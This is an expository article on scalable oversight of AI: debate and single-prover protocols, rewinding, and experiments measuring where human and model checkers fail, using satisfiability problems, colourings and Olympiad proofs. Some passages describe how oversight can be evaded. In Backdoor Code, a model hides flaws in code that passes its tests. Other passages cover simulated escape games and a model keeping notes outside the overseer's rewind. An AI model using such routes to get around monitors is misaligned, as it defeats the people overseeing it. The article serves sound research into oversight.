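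A judge can decide a debate by reading only a small part of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of the judge's calculation and Bob points to one step that is wrong. The judge reads only the location of the disputed logic gate, its claimed output and its two inputs, which take at most about log₂ s + 3 bits for a calculation with s gates. Checking all 1,280 clauses takes about 3,800 gates, so the judge reads only about 15 bits.

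These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the link to complexity theory an analogy and rest their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Experiments have to establish whether that claim holds for a given kind of question.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a fast test showing that it is composite. Alice splits the possible factors into ranges and says that each range contains none. To know which range to challenge, Bob would have to factor the number, which no known conventional algorithm can do quickly.

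Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid it by making the debaters write out the full argument, which gives up the savings from examining only one branch. Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, tries to keep those savings. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*:

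1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until a human can judge the question directly. Alice earns more when Bob's probabilities are further off and she has named the direction of the error correctly.

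Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so she gains little.

The guarantee for a truthful Alice mainly requires that she can answer every subquestion her argument raises and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. If Alice's argument is unstable, she may lose even though she is right. Bob's protection against false arguments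 does not depend on stability. The 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who then joined the project found and fixed the error.

Exact refutations fit these conditions badly. To show that no assignment works, Alice has to show that none works with x1 true and none works with x1 false. The conclusion fails if either subclaim fails, so ρ = 2 at every level. The theorem guarantees a truthful Alice a payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1) after d levels. A search tree with 500 million nodes has at least 28 levels, so the guaranteed payoff is at most about two billionths. Bob's probabilities would have to be at least that precise, and the computation needed grows with the square of the precision. The protocol is better suited to questions whose answers depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

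### One prover and a few human judgments

In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi raise another objection to debate, which is that it needs two equally able models, one of which argues for the truth. Their protocols instead use a single prover and are doubly efficient, meaning that the prover runs in polynomial time and the overseer does much less work than the prover.

Sum-check works with one prover, but it needs the whole computation in explicit mathematical form. Many tasks include steps that only a person can judge, such as whether a passage in a contract is acceptable. A person can answer that question but cannot evaluate a polynomial version of it at x = 3. Earlier work had shown that no efficient single-prover protocol handles every computation that includes such judgments, because the result could depend on each one being right.

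Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgments change. To get a false result accepted, a prover must then misreport more than that fraction. With ε = 1%, an overseer who checks 300 judgments at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is false. The rest of the protocol ensures that the prover asked the right questions and used the answers correctly. In a second version, the judgments or database entries must follow a low-degree polynomial. The overseer then needs to look up only one, but this version is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

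Many exact claims are not robust, because a single detail can make them false. One unacceptable clause makes "Every clause of this contract is acceptable" false, just as one false clause in a formula makes an assignment fail. An evaluator may be able to make some tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

### Rewinding the model

An overseer who runs an AI model on their own computers can save its state, ask a question, then restore that state and ask a different one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) bases a protocol on this. The model first works out a long encoded record of its computation but does not send it. The overseer then asks for a few entries, rewinding the model before each request. Because the model has no memory of the other requests, it can't adjust its answers to fit them.

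The protocol also assumes a robust computation. After a one-time preparation step, the overseer's work depends on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, apart from small factors, but hardly on the size of the computation. The honest prover's work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the computation. The guarantee does not rely on cryptography and holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the overseer does not rewind, so a model with access to outside files or another running program would need careful isolation.

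Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that used between 256 and 67 million judgments from a small image classifier, which stood in for a human. The overseer needed a median of about 76 judgments across this range. Checking became faster than redoing the computation only at about seven million judgments, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. The saving in judgments matters more when a person makes them.

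### Checkers who make mistakes

Most of these guarantees assume that the overseer carries out every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop this assumption in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Their overseer questions one model and accepts its claim only after enough checks have passed. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail by mistake.

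Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability 1/2, and a person carries out each check of a true claim correctly 98% of the time. After ten checks, the person accepts a false claim about 0.1% of the time and a true one 82% of the time. After 20 checks, false acceptances fall to about one in a million, but the person rejects a third of true claims. Splitting a large check into smaller ones helps only if each becomes easy enough to make up for the added opportunities for error.

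A person who checked the 300 rounds of sum-check by hand would have the same problem. Even if they got each round right 99.9% of the time, they would wrongly reject about a quarter of true counts. A program can do this arithmetic reliably, but a person or a language model has to make the remaining judgments, and an evaluator has to measure how often those are wrong.

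## Finding the point where an overseer fails

An overseer can fail by rejecting right answers or by accepting wrong ones. Let a be the share of right answers it accepts and b the share of wrong ones. Both can change with the instances' size n and clause density α, so an evaluator has to measure a(n, α) and b(n, α) separately. If an overseer accepts everything (a = b = 1) or tosses a coin (a = b = 1/2), its acceptance gives no information about whether an answer is right.

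The verification limit is strictly the size or hardness at which the overseer is as likely to accept a wrong answer (probability b) as a right one (probability a). In practice, the measured difference usually shrinks gradually and may never reach zero. A practical cut-off is the point where a − b falls to one half, which matches the definition of the reasoning limit. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the overseer's accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, and the usual correction for guessing turns this into a − b.

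### What an acceptance is worth

A user mainly wants to know how likely an accepted answer is to be right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give the formula. If the solver is right with probability s, the share of accepted answers that are right, called the precision, is

s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b).

The table uses invented numbers for an overseer whose two rates converge as formulas grow.

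| Variables | Right answers accepted (a) | Wrong answers accepted (b) | a − b | Precision if half of all answers are right | Precision if a tenth are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 98% | 84% |
| 100 | 95% | 15% | 0.80 | 86% | 41% |
| 200 | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 69% | 20% |
| 400 | 85% | 70% | 0.15 | 55% | 12% |
| 800 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 50% | 10% |

This overseer's verification limit is 200 variables. At 400 variables it still accepts 85% of right answers, so a test that used only right answers would make it look competent. The last column matters because solvers also get worse as formulas grow, so right answers become rarer as the overseer becomes less reliable.

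High precision doesn't prove that the overseer is any good. If a solver is right 95% of the time, an overseer who accepts everything has a precision of 95%. Lu and colleagues therefore subtract s from the precision and call the result the verifier gain. It works out at

s(1 − s)(a − b) / (s·a + (1 − s)·b),

which is zero whenever a = b. They tested the measure on 144 pairs of models by having one model answer repeatedly, up to ten times, until the other accepted. The calculated gain was a good predictor of the actual improvement.

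### Answers that are almost right

The rate b depends on how wrong the wrong answers are. A random assignment for a 3-SAT formula with 300 variables and 1,280 clauses makes about 160 clauses false. An overseer who checks 20 random clauses will find at least one false clause with probability 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93%. If the assignment makes only one clause false, an overseer who checks q of the m clauses finds it with probability q/m, which is 1.6% for 20 checks. Finding it 95% of the time would take 1,216 checks.

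If this overseer reads each clause correctly, it never rejects a right answer. Its rates on near misses are then a = 1 and b = 1 − q/m. The difference a − b is q/m, so the verification limit is at m = 2q clauses. If the overseer has time for 600 checks, the limit is 1,200 clauses, or about 280 variables near the threshold.

An overseer that reads every clause but misjudges 0.1% of them almost never accepts a wrong assignment, but it often rejects right ones when there are many clauses. It accepts a right assignment with probability 0.999^m, where m is the number of clauses. This probability falls to one half at about 693 clauses, or 162 variables, which is the overseer's limit. Because an overseer that samples clauses tends to accept wrong assignments instead, an evaluator should report how often an overseer makes each kind of error as well as its limit.

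Near misses are easy to generate. Near the threshold, flipping one variable in a satisfying assignment makes roughly two clauses false on average, and a program can try variables until a flip makes exactly one clause false. Near misses are also realistic, because a local-search solver that fails on a hard formula often gets stuck with only a few false clauses.

### GPT-4 as a checker of colourings

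An experiment from 2023 included near misses for graph colouring. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, generated 100 graphs with 10 to 17 vertices and gave GPT-4 five colourings of each to check:

- a right colouring with as few colours as possible;
- the same colouring with one vertex changed to match a neighbour;
- a colouring with an unnecessary extra colour, which counted as wrong;
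- a random colouring;
- one of GPT-4's own earlier attempts.

GPT-4 accepted 5 of the 118 right colourings and 25 of the 382 others, so a was 4% and b was 7%. An answer it accepted was slightly less likely to be right than one picked at random. It rejected nearly everything, often citing a clash on an edge that did not exist. It made up edges for 72 of the 100 right colourings in the first group. Heyman and Zylberberg later found the same kind of error in reasoning models solving colouring problems.

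Poor checking also undermined GPT-4's attempts to correct itself. Without self-critique, it coloured 16% of the graphs correctly. When it criticised and revised its own colourings for up to 15 rounds, it got 1% right. In 40 of these runs it produced a correct colouring at some point but never recognised it. When a reliable program checked its answers instead, it got nearly 40% right, but having the program pick from 15 independent answers worked equally well.

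GPT-4 is long obsolete, so these numbers are only of historical interest. The design is still good because it uses several kinds of wrong answer. To find a verification limit, an evaluator would need to repeat the test over a wider range of sizes and report both rates for each size.

### Checking an answer or solving the problem again

Checking an assignment only requires reading the clauses, so an overseer that does this should do no worse at the hardness peak. An evaluator can test this by varying the number of variables while fixing the number of clauses at 240, so that the overseer always has the same amount to read. With 80 variables the density is 3, with 55 the formula is close to the crossover, and with 30 the density is 8, where the evaluator would have to plant solutions. If the overseer accepts fewer correct answers at the crossover, it is probably solving the formula itself and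 comparing the results.

Language models seem to do this on other kinds of problem. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They had 15 models attempt every problem 64 times and measured difficulty by the average success rate. The same models then judged a sample of the answers, with four right and four wrong from each solver on each problem where possible.

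The models accepted fewer right answers as problems got harder, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues found that the models often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the one they were judging. In 39.1% of the cases where the models rejected a right answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake.

On mathematics problems that the models solved 10–30% of the time, even the better overseers averaged only about 65% accuracy, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. This corresponds to a − b = 0.3, which is past the verification limit. But the result may not apply to satisfying assignments, because most of the mathematics problems have no witness that an overseer can check without redoing much of the work.

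### Answers from stronger or similar models

An overseer's limit also depends on which model wrote the answers. On Zhou and colleagues' mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right answer, a − b would drop from 0.68 to 0.17. Every solver got the same problems, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the drop. Weak models' wrong answers often contained contradictions or obvious slips, while strong models' wrong answers tended to be internally consistent.

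Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tasks and found that overseers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different model family. Reasoning training made models better at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own, perhaps partly because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for two older families.

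One of the nine tasks was 3-SAT, and checking improved results more on it than on tests of factual knowledge. But the formulas were all satisfiable and had at most eight variables and eight clauses, so a random assignment would satisfy about half of them. Lu and colleagues did not report results by size or density, so we can't tell from their study where verification fails on satisfiability problems.

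### Olympiad proofs

Mathematical proofs are a useful comparison because a simple program can't check a proof written in ordinary language. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 answers that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave to recent Olympiad problems. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

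Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the steps. They published two different averages of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, and readers can calculate both shares from these averages.

| Overseer | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% |

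The weaker overseers failed by accepting almost everything, the opposite of GPT-4's behaviour on colourings. More reasoning helped, with gpt-oss-120B's score rising from 61 at its lowest effort setting to 75 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among several low-effort judgments did not help the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps that models got right with the share of their own steps that they judged correctly. The second share was usually higher, so they conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that accepted every step without checking would judge correctly only the steps it got right, making the two shares equal. A higher second share shows only that the model rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

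In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested newer overseers on the same answers. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8. They also had several models judge an answer separately and then combine their findings. Three copies of gpt-oss-120B working this way beat Claude Opus 4.6 working alone, at 8–16% of its cost. All the answers date from 2025, though, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that mistakes by stronger models would be harder to catch.

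### People at the hardness peak

Human overseers may have trouble with the same instances as solvers. For *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (2022), Franco, Doroc and colleagues recruited 24 people to decide whether 3-SAT formulas were satisfiable and 23 to decide whether a short enough route connected a set of cities. They compared the results with an earlier experiment on the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some subset of items reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit.

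Each 3-SAT formula appeared on screen as a row of light bulbs, one per clause, with three switches under each bulb. A bulb lit up when the switch settings satisfied its clause. The formulas had five variables and a density of 2, 4.8 or 7. The researchers had generated 1,000 formulas for each number of clauses and found that half were satisfiable at a density of 4.8. Crawford and Auton's equation for that density gives 8.2 with five variables, so it does not work for formulas this small.

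In all three problems, people were less accurate near the threshold. The last column, calculated from the published regression coefficients, shows how much lower the odds of a right answer were there.

| Problem | Size | Time limit | Average accuracy | Odds near the threshold, relative to elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% | 0.21 |
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | 0.12 |
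| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | 0.27 |

On 3-SAT, people were roughly 95% accurate away from the threshold and 80% accurate near it. The number of clauses affected how long people took but had no significant effect on their accuracy. They did worse on satisfiable formulas than on unsatisfiable ones, but better when a satisfiable formula had more solutions.

*The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski, 2024) reports the same drop in accuracy for the knapsack problem. Twenty people each attempted 56 instances in a brain scanner and answered 78% correctly on average. Near the threshold, the odds of a right answer were about a third of those elsewhere. Whether the right answer was "yes" or "no" had no clear effect on accuracy.

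These experiments show that people have trouble solving problems at the hardness peak. People didn't have to check their own answers, because every light bulb lit up when they found a satisfying assignment, so the experiments don't show whether checking is hard there too. To test people as overseers, an experimenter could switch off the bulbs, show a completed assignment and ask whether it works.

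Human overseers also tend to trust a system that is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people without specialist knowledge to answer difficult two-choice questions with the help of GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Some first read arguments for both answers, which helped when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

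An overseer who always agrees with GPT-4 would be 75% accurate on these questions with a − b = 0. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing every oversight method with this simple deference, and testing whether the method's advantage lasts as problems get harder. A generator with a difficulty setting is well suited to the second test.

### The gap between overseer and solver

The studies so far vary either the problem or the models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability between the two sides. In their games, a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". Each model gets separate Elo ratings, the system chess players use, for the two roles. A Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

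1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to the models' general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They model skill at a game as flat for players too weak to play it, then rising with general ability, and finally levelling off once players have nothing left to learn.

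The pattern varied between games. In debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. The researchers found similar results on PrOntoQA, a set of generated logic puzzles, but hardly any trend on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard reviews the code. Stronger Houdinis did much better, while stronger Guards did only slightly better.

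Engels and colleagues also modelled a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose the strongest model is 500 points above the first Guard, game skill rises one for one with general ability, and the rules give Guards a 200-point advantage. Overseeing the strongest model directly succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps of 250 points, each step succeeds 43% of the time, so both succeed 18% of the time. With three equal steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 16%, because each added step is another chance to fail. For a gap of 400 points, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt.

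An overseer's success depends on more than its ability. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable one model's answer was under a second model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this measure helped to flag wrong answers, and its effectiveness had no significant relation to the gap in accuracy between the two models. Models of similar size from different families could catch each other's errors.

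With a generator, an evaluator can measure a solver's reasoning limit and an overseer's verification limit in the same units. If the solver's limit is 80 variables and the overseer's is 50, then on problems with 50 to 80 variables, the solver can often find right answers that the overseer can't reliably tell from wrong ones.

### A short program can check any assignment

A few lines of code can perfectly check any assignment to a satisfiability problem, which is the obvious objection to using these problems to measure a verification limit. An overseer who can run code reaches that limit only at millions of clauses. To find a lower limit, the evaluator has to forbid tools or restrict the overseer's time, and the test may then measure only how carefully a model or a person reads a long list.

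The objection holds for satisfying assignments, but those tests are still of some use. The evaluator knows for certain which clauses are false and can set exactly how many there are, which is impossible with essays or research papers. Testing an overseer without tools can therefore show whether it checks only a sample of the clauses, misreads them or solves the problem again. Such a test doesn't measure how well the overseer would spot a flaw in an argument that no program can check.

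For claims that no solution exists, an overseer reaches a limit even with tools. A false refutation contains at least one invalid step. If there is only one, an overseer who samples q of the r steps finds it with probability q/r. Near the threshold, the number of steps in a DPLL solver's refutation doubles with every 11 variables or so. Doubling the overseer's time therefore lets it check refutations with only about 11 more variables, whereas it could check assignments with twice as many. An overseer with a thousandth of the time needed to check a whole refutation could fully check only refutations of problems with about 110 fewer variables.

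The evaluator can build convincing false refutations from matched pairs of formulas. A program takes an unsatisfiable formula and its refutation, reverses the sign of one literal in a clause so that the formula becomes satisfiable, and makes the same change wherever the refutation quotes that clause. Most of the steps are still valid, but the conclusion is now false. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2025) presents a benchmark that comes close to this kind of test. It asks models to write and check proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The best models did well but made systematic errors.

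The evaluator can also test the overseer on claims about how many satisfying assignments a formula has. A claim of exactly 1,024 looks as plausible as a claim of 1,025. For small formulas, the evaluator can get the true count from a counting program. The overseer could then try methods such as sum-check or debate, and the evaluator could measure whether they raise the hardness at which it fails.

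### A protocol for measuring the limit

The parts of a test for a given overseer fit together as follows.

1. Choose the claim: an assignment, a refutation or a count. Decide which tools and how much time the overseer gets.
2. Generate instances of at least five sizes. At each size, include some at the crossover and some well away from it.
3. For each instance, prepare a right answer and several wrong ones: a random one, a near miss and a real mistake by the model that the overseer is meant to supervise. Put them all in the same format, so that the layout doesn't reveal which are right.
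4. Show the overseer one answer at a time, and record whether it accepts, rejects or gives no verdict. Don't show it two answers to the same instance, because comparing them would make the task easier.
5. Calculate a and b for each size, density and kind of wrong answer. Fit a curve to a − b and find where it crosses one half.
6. Have the overseer solve similar instances itself. If its verification limit is no higher than its reasoning limit, it gains nothing from seeing a proposed answer.

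With N right and N wrong answers at a given size, the standard error of a − b is

√(a(1 − a)/N + b(1 − b)/N).

For a = 0.9, b = 0.4 and N = 100, this is 0.057, so the 95% interval is about ±0.11. A few hundred answers near the limit are enough for a useful estimate.

### Code review and research

Some of these results should carry over to reviewing code. The precision formula holds for any kind of answer. The near-miss calculation also applies when a program has one faulty function and the reviewer reads only some of its functions, or when a fault appears on only a few inputs and the reviewer tests a random sample. But a reviewer can't always judge functions one at a time, the way an overseer can judge clauses, because many faults come from how functions work together.

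In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, theirs were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. An evaluator who counted only the Guard's losses would have missed this and might have concluded that stronger models hide flaws better.

Research differs from satisfiability because each step of a proof can depend on all the earlier ones, and experts may disagree about whether a step is adequately justified. A limit of 200 variables therefore can't be translated into a length of proof or a size of program. But an evaluator can test whether the same factors, such as near misses, stronger solvers and more time, move the limit in both settings. If an oversight method fails to raise the limit on satisfiability, where every label is certain, that is a reason to doubt it elsewhere, though success would be weaker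 evidence that it works on research.

None of these studies varied clause density while a model or a person judged proposed assignments, so they don't show whether checking gets worse at the hardness peak. None measured how often a judge accepts an assignment as the number of false clauses falls from many to one, or fitted the number of variables or vertices beyond which checking fails. The human experiments at the threshold tested only solving, and the debates on PrOntoQA did not vary difficulty to find where the judge failed. The fixed-length test with 240 clauses would be an easy place to start, because it needs only a generator, a solver to label the answers and a few hundred judgments.
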